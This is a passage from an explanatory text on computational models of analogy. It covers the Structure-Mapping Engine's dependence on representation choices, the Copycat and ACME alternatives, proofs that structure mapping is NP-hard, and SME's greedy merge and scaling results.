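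2. **Mappings.** One mapping contains the two FLOW statements and the four pairs of objects that go with them: beaker and coffee, vial and ice cube, water and heat, pipe and bar. The other pairs the water with the coffee because both are liquids with flat tops.
3. **Inferences.** FLOW is part of the CAUSE statement about the water, so SME copies over the rest of that statement. Every object in it has a partner, and the result is

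```
CAUSE{GREATER[PRESSURE(coffee), PRESSURE(ice cube)],
      FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)}
```

4. **Scores.** The FLOW match has a belief of 0.79 and passes 0.63 to each pair of objects, which gives the mapping a score of 3.32. The liquid mapping still scores 2.44.

SME's top-ranked mapping therefore leads to the inference that heat flows because the *pressure* in the coffee is greater than the pressure in the ice cube. The target still includes the fact that the coffee is hotter, but nothing links that fact to the flow. SME's one check on its inferences would not catch this error, because it compares an inference only with target statements that have the same predicate, and the target now has no GREATER statement.

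Using the same style on both sides would not solve the problem, as the table shows.

| Difference in the water | Difference in the heat | What SME infers drives the heat |
|---|---|---|
| GREATER[PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)] | GREATER[TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)] | The difference in temperature |
| GREATER[PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)] | HOTTER-THAN(coffee, ice cube) | A difference in pressure |
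| HIGHER-PRESSURE-THAN(beaker, vial) | HOTTER-THAN(coffee, ice cube) | A difference in pressure |

Only the first row separates the relation the two differences share, that one quantity exceeds another, from the quantity being compared, pressure or temperature. A person might write the facts this way after noticing that pressure and temperature play the same role, and would then have already worked out much of the analogy. But a person might also write every comparison this way out of habit, without any analogy in mind.

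Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) give a similar example in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. SME could not match LOUDER(Fred, Gina) with BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee), but it could if both statements were written as comparisons of quantities, as in GREATER[LOUDNESS(Fred), LOUDNESS(Gina)]. It could then also infer that a megaphone would do for Gina what stilts would do for Peewee.

### The red ball and other choices

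The choice between an attribute and a function, as with the red ball, matters in the same way. Falkenhainer and colleagues note that RED(block) and COLOR(block) = red are logically equivalent, but that structure-mapping treats them differently. For example, suppose that a red lamp makes some workers leave a room, and a high-pitched siren makes some sailors leave a deck. With attributes, the two descriptions are

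```
CAUSE{RED(lamp), LEAVE(workers, room)}
CAUSE{HIGH-PITCHED(siren), LEAVE(sailors, deck)}
```

RED and HIGH-PITCHED are different attributes, so they cannot match, and SME drops the match between the two CAUSE statements as well. Only the LEAVE statements still match. By the published rules, SME would go on to infer that something red made the sailors leave the deck. With functions, the descriptions are

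```
CAUSE{EQUALS[COLOR(lamp), red], LEAVE(workers, room)}
CAUSE{EQUALS[PITCH(siren), high], LEAVE(sailors, deck)}
```

Now everything matches. The lamp corresponds to the siren, colour to pitch, and red to high.

Falkenhainer and colleagues used both forms in their description of the story about Karla the hawk. They wrote the hunter's happiness as a function with the value "high", but his warlike nature as an attribute. They assume that a reasoner has a fact in only one of the two forms at any time. Including both forms of a fact would often produce a match, but if both appeared in both descriptions, the fact would count twice towards the score.

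Whoever encodes the facts also chooses what counts as an object. Desai (1997), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, notes that the heat-flow analogy works only if heat is represented as an object that moves from the coffee to the ice cube. In "coffee is like a drug", heat seems to be an attribute of the coffee, and SME should ignore it. Desai adds that people won't necessarily give corresponding relations the same number of arguments in the same order. SME pairs arguments by position, so if someone wrote FLOW(heat, coffee, ice cube, bar), SME would pair the beaker with the heat.

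### The charge of hindsight

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, based a general criticism on this sensitivity. They use *high-level perception* to mean making sense of complex data at a conceptual level, as when someone comes to understand the Iran-Contra affair in terms of Watergate. This process produces a *representation*, an organised description of the situation. SME starts from such descriptions and does not produce them.

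Chalmers and colleagues argue that anyone who writes a description for SME has to make many somewhat arbitrary choices, and that the program's performance is highly sensitive to each one. They found that the descriptions in every published example had just the right form for the intended analogy, and concluded that people had written them at least partly with that analogy in mind.

Chalmers and colleagues made the same complaint about BACON, a program whose creators said it could rediscover scientific laws such as Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, while BACON received only the relevant figures, neatly arranged. They called this "20-20 hindsight".

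The derivation above supports their point about sensitivity, since changing one statement turned a correct explanation into a wrong one. It does not show that anyone chose the published form to get the right answer.

Chalmers and colleagues also made a much stronger claim, that building a description cannot be separated from mapping it "even in principle". If they are right, SME cannot be defended by saying that some other module will one day supply the descriptions. They argue that the analogy itself determines which aspects of a situation matter. Desai's examples illustrate this. To understand "life is a journey", a hearer has to select a few facts from everything they know about life, and the resulting description would probably not work for "life is a bed of roses" or "life is like a box of chocolates".

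An experiment by Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Gentner shows that comparison can affect what people see. As Forbus and colleagues describe it, people listed what pairs of drawn creatures had in common. They said that an ambiguous creature and its partner both had three prongs when the partner clearly had three, and that both had four when the partner had four. A module that described each drawing once, before any comparison, could not have produced both answers.

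### Copycat

Copycat, a program that Melanie Mitchell developed with Douglas Hofstadter, builds its descriptions while it looks for the analogy. To make this feasible, it deals only with strings of letters. One of its problems is: if abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to? Small procedures called *codelets* do three kinds of work:

1. **Describing the strings.** Some codelets look for groups and sequences. They can find that b is the successor of a in the alphabet, that c is the successor of b, and that aabbcc consists of the groups aa, bb and cc.
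2. **Pairing the parts.** Others propose correspondences, such as a with aa, b with bb and c with cc. This pairs a letter with a group, so the program has to let one concept stand in for the other. Mitchell and Hofstadter call this a *slippage*.
3. **Proposing a rule.** Others look for a rule that turns abc into abd, for example "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". After the slippage, the rule becomes "replace the rightmost group with its successor", and the answer is aabbdd.

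If the program had not grouped the letters, the same rule would have changed only the last c, giving aabbcd.

The program interleaves the three kinds of codelet in a partly random order, so a promising correspondence can affect which groups it looks for next. A number called the *temperature* controls how readily concepts slip. It starts high and falls as the program settles on an interpretation. If the program gets stuck, the temperature can rise again, and codelets then take apart some of the description so the program can build a new one.

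The same string can therefore receive different descriptions. In rssttt, Copycat sometimes describes ttt as a group of the letter t and sometimes as a group of three. Given abc:abd, the first description suggests the answer rssuuu, which replaces the group's letter with the next one in the alphabet. The second suggests rsstttt, because the groups have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and the last length increases to 4. For 3:6::2:?, a person had to choose the relation before SME could start, whereas Copycat makes such choices itself.

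Slippages also allow relations with different names to match. For example, Copycat might be told that abc changes to abd and asked what kji changes to. It can describe abc as a sequence of successors and kji as a sequence of predecessors, and let "successor" slip into "predecessor". The rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor" then becomes "replace the rightmost letter with its predecessor", which gives kjh. If the program instead reads kji from right to left, "rightmost" slips into "leftmost", and the answer is lji.

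The program can choose only among slippages its designers foresaw. A network called the *Slipnet* lists the concepts that may stand in for one another, and each link has a number that affects how likely the slippage is. Each concept also has a *conceptual depth*, and deeper concepts slip less readily. Mitchell and Hofstadter set all of these by hand.

### The reply

Forbus and colleagues answered the criticism in 1998. They agree that the result of a comparison depends crucially on the descriptions. They treat a description as one person's *construal* of a situation, meaning the knowledge that person might use in a particular context. People construe things differently, so we should expect different results. This fits Gentner's aim of explaining human thought, but a machine still needs a good construal to reach useful conclusions.

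SME's defenders also deny that its descriptions contain only what the analogy needs. The water example includes the diameters and the flat tops, and both lead to rival mappings that SME has to reject. This is true, but the people who wrote the descriptions also chose these distractions. SME can handle all of them, whereas it cannot handle HOTTER-THAN, a different name for the right relation.

Descriptions produced by other programs are better evidence, because nobody shaped them for a particular analogy. In 1989, Falkenhainer and colleagues warned that adjusting SME for each new example would produce only a collection of "wind-up toys". To avoid this, they kept a fixed set of rules for each kind of comparison, built a standard vocabulary for all their experiments, and tested SME on the output of two programs that simulate physical processes. SME found fewer spurious interpretations with the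 descriptions of water flow and heat flow from one of these programs, GIZMO, than with many of the simpler handwritten ones. A later system, MARS, used SME to transfer equations from one thermodynamics problem to another, and took its description of the solved problem from a separate teaching program.

Programs that simulate physics typically describe many processes with the same few terms, such as quantities that rise, fall or exceed one another. With this shared vocabulary, statements about pressure and temperature have the same form whether or not anyone plans to compare them. The designers still had to choose how to write the facts down, which the HOTTER-THAN example shows to be so important, but they chose once for a whole field instead of for a single analogy. The vocabulary would be less help in comparing a physical process with a lawsuit.

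### Alternating between mapping and description

Forbus and colleagues' main evidence against the inseparability claim is PHINEAS, the program that used SME to derive a theory of heat flow from one of water flow. SME's proposed theory was incomplete because the path for the heat was only a placeholder. PHINEAS therefore checked whether its background knowledge could justify each inference. That knowledge included, for instance, the facts that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an object immersed in a liquid is in contact with it. New facts of this kind can lead to further matches, which raise further questions. Falkenhainer called this the *map/analyse cycle*. At the end, PHINEAS simulated the new theory and checked whether it would produce the observed changes.

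In PHINEAS, the mapping changes the description and the new description changes the mapping, as Chalmers and colleagues required, but SME remains a separate part. Forbus and colleagues conclude that two processes can depend heavily on each other without being inseparable. Their example is the lungs and the circulation of the blood, which depend on each other but which biologists usefully study as separate systems. They suggest that the same cycle could explain the ambiguous creature, because a first comparison could indicate three prongs and the viewer would then look for three. They had not built a program that did this, but their explanation makes the drawings much weaker evidence that the processes are inseparable.

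PHINEAS also shows that such a system does not have to be small. Its vocabulary had 174 relations, compared with Copycat's 26, and it worked with 88 statements of relations in a typical problem, compared with Copycat's 15.

PHINEAS still needs a suitable starting vocabulary. Its first comparison, between the behaviour of the flowing water and that of the hot horseshoe, works because both descriptions use the same terms for changing quantities. If the temperatures had been recorded with a predicate such as HOTTER-THAN, that part of the comparison would have failed before the cycle could begin.

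Forbus and colleagues also criticized Copycat for relying on hand-coding, the same charge made against SME. In their puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to decide whether Mercury, Venus, Earth changes to Mercury, Venus, Mars or to Mercury, Venus, Jupiter. SME could choose Mars if it had descriptions of the order of the planets and of the alphabet. Copycat could do so only if somebody had already added a link in the Slipnet between being closer to the sun and coming earlier in the alphabet, which would apply to little besides this puzzle.

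The comparison is fair to Copycat, but SME's advantage depends on the order of the planets and the order of the letters being written in the same form, such as GREATER applied to two quantities. If someone wrote CLOSER-TO-SUN(Venus, Earth) and EARLIER-THAN(b, c), SME would fail too. Both programs therefore need human help before they can relate planets to letters. Copycat needs a link for each pair of concepts, while SME needs a consistent way of writing each subject, which is less work when there are many subjects to compare.

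Copycat also starts from statements about which letters are in a string and in what order. It has no information about the letters' shapes, so it could not detect that b is p upside down. Chalmers and colleagues acknowledged that this falls far short of real perception. But Copycat selects which groups and sequences to describe, which SME cannot do.

### Are the two sides explaining the same thing?

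Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, argued that the dispute between structure-mapping and high-level perception rested on a misunderstanding. Structure-mapping takes what they call a *horizontal* view, which looks for a process common to analogies on any subject and assumes that the descriptions already exist. High-level perception takes a *vertical* view, which follows one analogy from simple data to a finished description, and a complete theory would need both views.

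Morrison and Dietrich also distinguished understanding an analogy from producing one. Chalmers and colleagues had written that SME "is said to discover" the analogy between the atom and the solar system. But SME is given both sides of the comparison, like a student whose teacher says that the atom is like the solar system, whereas Rutherford had to think of the solar system himself. Morrison and Dietrich concluded that hand-coded descriptions may be legitimate in a model of understanding, though they conceded that SME does not explain where descriptions come from.

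Desai replied that understanding an analogy requires many of the same choices. A student who hears that the atom is like the solar system still has to decide which facts about the solar system to consider and how to organise them. A description that already has the right facts in the right form makes this task much easier, even when the analogy itself is given.

Desai's point seems correct, and the HOTTER-THAN case illustrates it. In that case, the analogy was given, the right objects corresponded, and both descriptions were true and included the relevant facts, but the explanation was still wrong. But Morrison and Dietrich are right that the programs do different jobs. SME's need for a good description does not undermine its account of what happens once it has one.

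### Why not let similar relations match?

Gentner argued in 1983 that the simplest remedy, letting HOTTER-THAN match GREATER because their meanings are close, leads to a regress. If two relations may match because they are similar, the theory has to explain what makes them similar. If the explanation is that they have similar parts, the similarity of the parts needs explaining too, and so on. The regress stops only if some parts are identical, so Gentner assumed that similar relations share identical components.

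A designer can also stop the regress by supplying the similarities, as Mitchell and Hofstadter did in the Slipnet. This works in practice but leaves the similarities unexplained. Gentner's argument is therefore a good reason to want identical parts somewhere, but it does not show that those parts have to be the predicates somebody happened to write down. For example, HOTTER-THAN and GREATER are different predicates, but they share a component, because being hotter means having a greater temperature.

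### Tiered identicality

Forbus and colleagues accept that identicality is sometimes too strict, and describe a version called *tiered identicality*. It allows two different relations to match if this gives a substantially better or more useful mapping and there is a principled reason for pairing them.

One such reason comes from Falkenhainer's technique of *minimal ascension*, which PHINEAS used. The program has a taxonomy that places specific predicates under general ones, and it lets two relations match if they have a close common ancestor. For example, HIGHER-PRESSURE-THAN and HOTTER-THAN might both fall under a general relation for having more of a quantity. In the third row of the table above, the two differences would then match, and SME would correctly infer that heat flows because the coffee is hotter.

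The second row would still fail. GREATER and HOTTER-THAN might have a common ancestor, but their arguments are of different kinds. GREATER takes functions, such as PRESSURE(beaker), while HOTTER-THAN takes objects, such as the coffee. SME pairs functions with functions and objects with objects, so it would discard the match.

With minimal ascension, people still have to build the taxonomy and decide how close a common ancestor must be. Forbus and colleagues point out that taxonomies have other uses, so the people who build them are less free to tailor them to a particular analogy than people who build a Slipnet. But minimal ascension helps only if the encoder gave the two relations the same kind of arguments.

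### Re-representation

Forbus and colleagues prefer *re-representation*, in which the program rewrites the descriptions until identical predicates appear. This is Gentner's idea of breaking relations into components, turned into a step that a program can take during the comparison. For the heat example, the program would need the rule

```
HOTTER-THAN(x, y)  →  GREATER[TEMPERATURE(x), TEMPERATURE(y)]
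```

Applying the rule restores the original description, and SME again finds the right explanation. The failed comparison also contains a clue that rewriting might help. It leaves both the pressure statement and HOTTER-THAN without a match, although the pressure statement is about the beaker and the vial, and HOTTER-THAN is about the objects matched with them, the coffee and the ice cube. A program could therefore concentrate on rewriting those two statements instead of its whole description.

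Forbus and colleagues cite some evidence that people learn to do something similar. Laura Kotovsky and Gentner asked four-year-olds whether a pattern of black, grey, black went better with big, little, big or with big, big, little. At first the children did no better than chance. They could learn to see the match after intensive practice with patterns of one kind, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry. Forbus and colleagues speculate that young children describe each subject in their own way, and gradually acquire standard descriptions as they learn a language and a culture. The results fit this explanation, but the children may simply have learned to pay attention to the arrangement.

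If the speculation is right, people don't need to reconcile descriptions for every analogy, because a shared language has already made many of them alike. A program with a standard vocabulary has a similar advantage. Without one, someone has to supply the rewriting rules, or a way of learning them, and decide when the program should stop trying new ones. Any fact can be rewritten in many ways, so a program with enough freedom could make almost any two descriptions look alike. Requiring a looser match to be clearly better or more useful limits this, but people still have to decide how much better is enough.

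### Soft constraints

ACME, the computer model that Holyoak and Thagard published in 1989, abandoned the strict rule. It represents each possible pairing as a node in a network. Consistent pairings strengthen each other, and competing ones weaken each other. A pairing also gains strength if it matters for the reasoner's purpose or if its two items have similar meanings, but similar meanings are not required. The program runs until the network settles, and the strongest pairings form the interpretation.

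In the heat example, the water description contains HIGHER-PRESSURE-THAN(beaker, vial) and WIDER-THAN(beaker, vial), and the heat description contains HOTTER-THAN(coffee, ice cube). ACME can pair HOTTER-THAN with either water relation without a common ancestor. But both water relations connect the beaker with the vial, so structure supports them equally. The CAUSE statement, which connects pressure with flow, does not help because the heat description has no CAUSE statement to pair with it. The choice then depends on the other two influences, so someone has to specify that pressure is more like temperature than width is, or that pressure matters more.

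SME with minimal ascension would not need this information. It joins matches that belong to the same larger statement in the base, so it would combine the pressure and flow matches, which both fall under CAUSE. Here, the strict treatment of structure makes up for some missing knowledge about meaning.

ACME's soft constraints can also cause it to mix different interpretations. Forbus and colleagues discuss a cross-mapping in which a robot repairs another robot in one picture and a person repairs a robot in the other. SME produces one mapping based on the objects and another based on the roles, and people also keep the two separate. ACME gives a single answer that combines them.

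People have to give ACME the descriptions, the degrees of similarity and the marks of importance. Hofstadter therefore made the same complaint about it as about SME, writing that Holyoak and Thagard's approach reduces each real situation to "a tiny, frozen caricature of itself".

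## Why does mapping become hard as descriptions grow?

The heat-flow example uses only 14 items to describe the water and 10 to describe the heat. The description of a physics problem and its worked solution can contain more than 400. Mapping descriptions of that size may be impractically slow, even if every predicate is well chosen.

### The step that can explode

Falkenhainer and colleagues analysed how the work in each step of the 1989 Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) grows with N, the number of items in a description. Most steps take little computation. To propose matches, SME compares the items in the base with those in the target, so doubling the length of both descriptions roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. These comparisons could produce as many as N² match hypotheses, but they usually produced fewer than 5N, because two relations can match only if they have the same name.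 Scoring took 70 to 80% of the running time, yet most examples needed only a few seconds on a computer of the time.

The exception is the end of the merging step, where SME combines partial mappings into global mappings. The 1989 version builds every consistent combination to which no further match can be added. In the worst case, all the facts use the same predicate and nothing connects them:

```
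Base:    RED(a1), RED(a2), ..., RED(aN)
Target:  RED(b1), RED(b2), ..., RED(bN)
```

Under the rules for literal similarity, which match attributes, any fact in the base can match any fact in the target. If each has N facts, the first base fact has N possible partners, the second has N − 1 left, and so on, which gives N! = N × (N − 1) × ... × 1 global mappings.

| Facts on each side | Global mappings |
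|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion mappings a second, a computer would need about 77 years to list those for 20 facts.

Varied predicates reduce the number of possible mappings. If the ten facts on each side use five predicates twice each, there are 2⁵ = 32 mappings, and if they use ten different predicates, there is one. Connections between the facts also help, because a match between two higher-order statements fixes the partners of everything beneath them. In the best case, all the match hypotheses lie beneath a single consistent match, and SME has one mapping to build. Deep descriptions can still allow many mappings, because SME proposes a match between any two statements with the same predicate, whatever lies above them.

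Falkenhainer and colleagues concluded that SME would perform badly on a large jumble of unconnected, repetitive facts and well on a complex argument or theory. They occasionally saw worst-case behaviour in the last step of merging. An earlier step, which joins matches that belong to the same larger statement in the base, could in principle behave the same way, but it was very quick in practice because such matches are almost always consistent.

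### What it means for mapping to be NP-hard

A task may be easy even if one program for it is slow, because a faster program might exist. For example, if each side has 20 identical facts, a program that lists every mapping will be slow because there are so many. But all the mappings are equally good, so if only one is needed, a program could pair the facts in the order they appear.

Computer scientists therefore also classify problems, independently of any program. They generally count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as N² or N³. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no problems. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed solution showing that the answer is yes, even if finding that solution seems to require a long search.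 A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, but nobody has proved this.

An example shows why finding the best mapping might be NP-hard. Suppose the base lists who knows whom in a town, with statements such as KNOWS(x, y), and the target describes ten people who all know one another. The target then contains 90 statements, because each of the ten people knows nine others. A mapping can cover all 90 only if the town contains ten people who all know one another. A program that always found the largest mapping would therefore determine whether the town contains such a group. Deciding whether a group of any given size exists is the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

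Veale and Keane (1997), in *The Competence of Sub-Optimal Theories of Structure Mapping on Hard Analogies*, proved that structure-mapping is NP-hard, and a group including Patricia Evans and Iris van Rooij published another proof in 2008. If P and NP differ, any algorithm that always finds the best mapping must take impractically long on some large inputs. Those inputs may never arise in practice, and the result does not apply to a program that accepts a good mapping instead of the best one.

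### Which descriptions are hard?

If people map large descriptions quickly, those descriptions might have some feature that makes the task easier. van Rooij, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, looked for such features. They compared the solar system and the atom with an analogy between a composer and a general, which they adapted from work by Tony Veale. The composer controls an orchestra and affects an audience, just as the general controls an army and affects a society. Written in Gentner's notation, the two descriptions are roughly

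```
PART-OF(listener, audience)         PART-OF(civilian, society)
AFFECT(composer, audience)          AFFECT(general, society)
CONTROL(composer, orchestra)        CONTROL(general, army)
PART-OF(percussion, orchestra)      PART-OF(artillery, army)
PART-OF(drum, percussion)           PART-OF(cannon, artillery)
```

The two analogies are about the same size but differ in other ways:

| | Solar system and atom | Composer and general |
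|---|---|---|
| Items in each description | 11 and 9 | 11 and 11 |
| Highest order of a predicate | 4 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Most uses of one predicate | 2 | 3 |
| Objects in each description | 2 | 6 |

To test whether a feature is responsible for the difficulty, van Rooij and colleagues treat its size, k, separately from the size of the whole input, n. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for that feature if some algorithm always solves it in at most

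f(k) · nᶜ

steps, where c is a constant. The function f may grow explosively, but it depends only on k. The algorithm can therefore handle very large inputs as long as k is small.

Van Rooij and colleagues found that mapping remains intractable even if the descriptions are shallow, each predicate occurs only a few times and has few arguments, and few statements lie beneath others. It also remains intractable if the descriptions are very deep for their size. They conclude that neither flatness nor repetition, alone or in combination, is the source of the difficulty, contrary to the natural reading of the 1989 analysis.

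The number of objects does make a difference. Mapping is fixed-parameter tractable for this number if all the predicates are *ordered*, meaning that the order of their arguments matters, as it does for GREATER but not for AND. Roughly speaking, once the objects have partners, parallel connectivity determines which statements can match. An algorithm can therefore try each way of pairing the objects and check the rest quickly. With o objects on each side, some of which may have no partner, the number of possible pairings is

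Σ C(o, k)² · k!  (summed over k from 0 to o)

where C(o, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of o. This gives 7 pairings for the solar system and the atom, and 13,327 for the composer and the general. It also explains why the case of N identical facts seemed to be about flatness and repetition: there, each new fact brought a new object with it. But the result has limited scope, since most descriptions contain some unordered predicates.

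Wareham, Evans and van Rooij (2011), in *What Does (and Doesn't) Make Analogical Problem Solving Easy?*, extended the analysis to other parts of reasoning by analogy. SME can quickly produce the inferences that follow from a given mapping, but they found that selecting the inferences most relevant to a problem is intractable in general, as is retrieving the stored case with the best structural match. They also found earlier explanations of how experts retrieve cases quickly incomplete, including the suggestion that experts store small, abstract descriptions.

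These results rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. The general claim that mapping is intractable assumes that P and NP differ, which was still an open question in late 2026. The claims that particular features do not help assume that the classes FPT and W[1] differ. FPT contains the fixed-parameter tractable problems, and W[1] contains those and others that researchers believe are not fixed-parameter tractable. Neither assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

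The refutation still removes one reason to believe the second assumption, that FPT and W[1] differ, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that they do. They could differ anyway, so the refutation weakens the support for the results about depth and repetition without overturning them. It does not affect the proofs that mapping is NP-hard.

### The greedy merge

In 1990 Forbus and a colleague, Oblinger, replaced SME's exhaustive search with a *greedy merge*, which makes the best available choice at each point and never reconsiders it. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, describe how the current version works. It combines *kernels*, each of which consists of a match between two statements and all the matches beneath it. The program proceeds as follows:

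1. It scores the kernels and sorts them from highest to lowest.
2. It begins a mapping with the highest-scoring kernel.
3. It goes down the list and adds each kernel that is consistent with the mapping so far.
4. It begins another mapping with the best kernel it has not yet used.

By default, the program stops after three mappings, or earlier if a new mapping scores less than 80% of the best. Before it builds whole mappings, it merges kernels that belong to the same larger statement in the base. In the heat-flow example, it would still join the pressure difference to the flow of water, because both are arguments of CAUSE.

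A small case with invented scores shows how the greedy merge can miss the best mapping:

| Kernel | Objects it pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | x with p, y with q, z with r | 5 |
| B | x with s | 3 |
| C | y with t | 3 |
| D | z with u | 3 |

Kernel A conflicts with each of the others, but B, C and D are consistent with one another. The program starts with A, cannot add anything, and ends up with a mapping that scores 5. The best mapping combines B, C and D and scores 9. The program would find it on its second attempt, which starts from B. But if there were two more kernels that each scored 5 and conflicted with every other kernel, the program would use up its three attempts on the kernels that score 5 and never find the best mapping.

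Forbus and colleagues have not seen a large kernel crowd out many small ones like this in realistic descriptions. They have seen the program fail when many large kernels conflict with one another, particularly in complex diagrams. In the original test, the greedy merge found the same best mapping as the exhaustive search for 52 of 56 analogies from SME's library. The 56 analogies included comparisons between physical phenomena, stories and descriptions of objects, but SME's developers had collected them.

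An independent test by Grootswagers in 2013, summarised by Forbus and colleagues, gave broadly similar results. Grootswagers wrote new versions of both programs and found that they agreed on 87.5% of artificially generated pairs of structures, and on 99.89% of comparisons between plays from the examples used to test ACME, Holyoak and Thagard's program. Grootswagers still thought that some exhaustive methods would model analogy better. Forbus and colleagues reply that the running time of those methods grows factorially with either the number of objects or the number of statements.

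SME avoids the consequences of NP-hardness by accepting approximate answers, so its output may differ from the best mapping as the theory defines it. Forbus and colleagues consider this plausible for a model of human thought, since people compare things quickly and sometimes settle on a poor interpretation. They also suggest, while leaving the question open, that people's descriptions may be suited to a greedy process and that a failure of the process could be a sign that a description needs rewriting.

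### The dispute over hard metaphors

Veale and Keane questioned how well such approximate methods handle hard analogies. Metaphors that compare two professions, such as composer and general, are a good test because they can involve many objects and repeated relations with no higher-order relation to connect them.

Under the current program's rules, the greedy merge should solve the small version above. The three PART-OF statements on each side give nine possible matches, and AFFECT and CONTROL give one each, for a total of 11 kernels. Five are correct, and each of these shares at least one pair of objects with another correct kernel. For example, AFFECT and CONTROL both pair the composer with the general. A shared pair scores higher because more than one match supports it. No wrong kernel has this advantage, so the program adds the five correct ones first.

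A larger version can also produce tied mappings. If the orchestra has four sections and the army has four branches, PART-OF allows 4! = 24 ways to pair them, all with the same score. People would presumably pair percussion with artillery because both are loud, but the description does not include that fact. An exhaustive search would not break the tie, because the 24 mappings are equally good by structural standards. The program needs more knowledge, such as what each section or branch does and with what effect.

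Ferguson, Forbus and Gentner replied to Veale's work in *On the Proper Treatment of Noun-Noun Metaphor* (1997), a critique of Sapper, the program Veale and Keane had proposed for such metaphors. The 2017 paper suggests two general remedies for cases where the greedy merge performs badly. One is to consider more mappings or rule some out in advance, and the other is to build descriptions that contain more relevant structure. The second remedy suits a person who knows why percussion resembles artillery, but it concedes part of the criticism, because SME can then handle flat metaphors only if something else first adds structure to their descriptions.

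### Extending a mapping bit by bit

Some tasks supply the facts gradually. In an experiment that Forbus and colleagues summarise, people read passages one sentence at a time, each containing an extended metaphor. One passage described a debate as a race throughout, and its last sentence said that the speaker left his opponent "far behind him at the finish line". Another described the debate as a war until that same last sentence. People took longer to read the sentence when the metaphor had changed, which suggests that they had been building on one mapping as they read.

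Since 1994, SME has been able to extend a mapping when new facts arrive. It creates matches for them and adds any new kernels that fit the existing mapping. MARS, a program that solves thermodynamics problems by analogy, uses this to import an equation from a solved problem, calculate a new value and extend the mapping with the result.

Early facts can be misleading, so SME can also discard its mappings and repeat the merge with the kernels it already has. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues explain in the *Supplemental Material* to the 2017 paper that SME estimates how much of the possible score its current mappings capture, and that a low estimate suggests repeating the merge. Another program or a person has to decide when to do so.

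### Predicates that occur everywhere

Repetition still causes unnecessary work, even with a greedy merge. If a solved problem and a new one each contain 20 equations, the equals sign alone gives 400 possible matches, most of them useless. The program cannot ignore equations, because solving the problem may depend on finding the right pair.

SME therefore lets the designers of a larger system declare certain predicates *ubiquitous*. Sharing a ubiquitous predicate is not enough for two statements to match, but they can match as arguments of larger statements that match. For example, two equations can correspond if they play the same part in two explanations. Forbus and colleagues recommend this treatment for predicates such as = and AND, but never for CAUSE or IMPLIES, which connect the statements in an explanation.

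Without this rule, the number of match hypotheses rose by an average of 183% in thermodynamics problems and 34% in physics problems. The number did not change in stories about moral decisions, where AND was the only ubiquitous predicate. Designers have to choose the list of ubiquitous predicates for a whole subject rather than for each example, which limits how far they can tailor it to get a desired answer.

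### How large a description can SME handle?

In theory, SME's running time now grows no faster than n² log n, where n is the number of items in a description. There can be at most about n² kernels, and sorting them takes the most time. For 20 unconnected facts about 20 objects, n is 40 and n² log n is about 8,500 (with base-2 logarithms), whereas the exhaustive version would list 2.4 × 10¹⁸ mappings.

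Forbus and colleagues tested the program on 5,843 comparisons from five earlier projects. Other programs produced most of the descriptions, and the Educational Testing Service, which sets examinations in the United States, supplied those for physics. The geometric analogies are the kind that Evans's program solved, and the oddity task is to pick which of six pictures does not belong. The last column compares the number of match hypotheses with the number there would be if every object matched every object and every expression matched every expression.

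| Task | Comparisons | Relations per description (average) | Relations (largest) | Match hypotheses, as a share of the maximum (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric analogies | 873 | 16 | 112 | 32% |
| Oddity task | 3,409 | 20 | 168 | 30% |
| Thermodynamics problems | 4 | 89 | 282 | 3% |
| Physics problems | 1,137 | 87 | 298 | 2% |
| Moral decisions | 420 | 31 | 46 | 4% |

The largest descriptions were therefore far from the worst case. The physics problems contained 32 objects on average, so a small number of objects cannot explain why SME could handle them. The greedy merge and the variety of predicates are more likely explanations.

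The article reports how running time grew, but not how many seconds the comparisons took. In four of the tasks, growth followed n² log n, and the formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in running time. The fit for thermodynamics means little because there were only four comparisons. For moral decisions, the formula accounted for a little over 36%. Size alone cannot predict the time exactly, since two medium-sized descriptions with many predicates in common may take longer to compare than two larger ones with few. Adding facts can even speed up the program if they connect statements that were previously separate, because the program then has fewer kernels to merge.

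By a common estimate, people can hold only about four chunks of information in mind at once, but Forbus and colleagues think that a model of analogy has to handle between 10 and 100 relations. They acknowledge that their descriptions may be two or three times larger than necessary, but some problems would still need 20 or 30 relations. They suggest that a chunk may be a whole connected structure instead of a single relation. They cite evidence that people remember far more in subjects they know well, and more from meaningful text than from scrambled text. They also cite studies of analogy in which higher-order relations helped people carry out large mappings. If they are right, connected knowledge makes mapping easier for people as well as for SME.

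## How does a machine find a useful analogy in a large memory?

The greedy merge lets the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) compare two large descriptions quickly, but a reasoner with a new problem has only one of them, the target. It must find the other, the base, among a great many cases in memory. The most accurate method would be to run SME on the target and every stored case, and keep the case with the highest score. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), in *MAC/FAC*, rejected this method as too slow. On their computer, SME took between 1 and 11 seconds per comparison, and about 4 on average. At that rate, searching a million cases would take about 46 days.

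Faster computers reduce the search time, but the work still grows in proportion to the number of cases. Forbus and colleagues also thought it implausible that a brain could build a separate network of match hypotheses for every memory in the short time it takes to be reminded of something.

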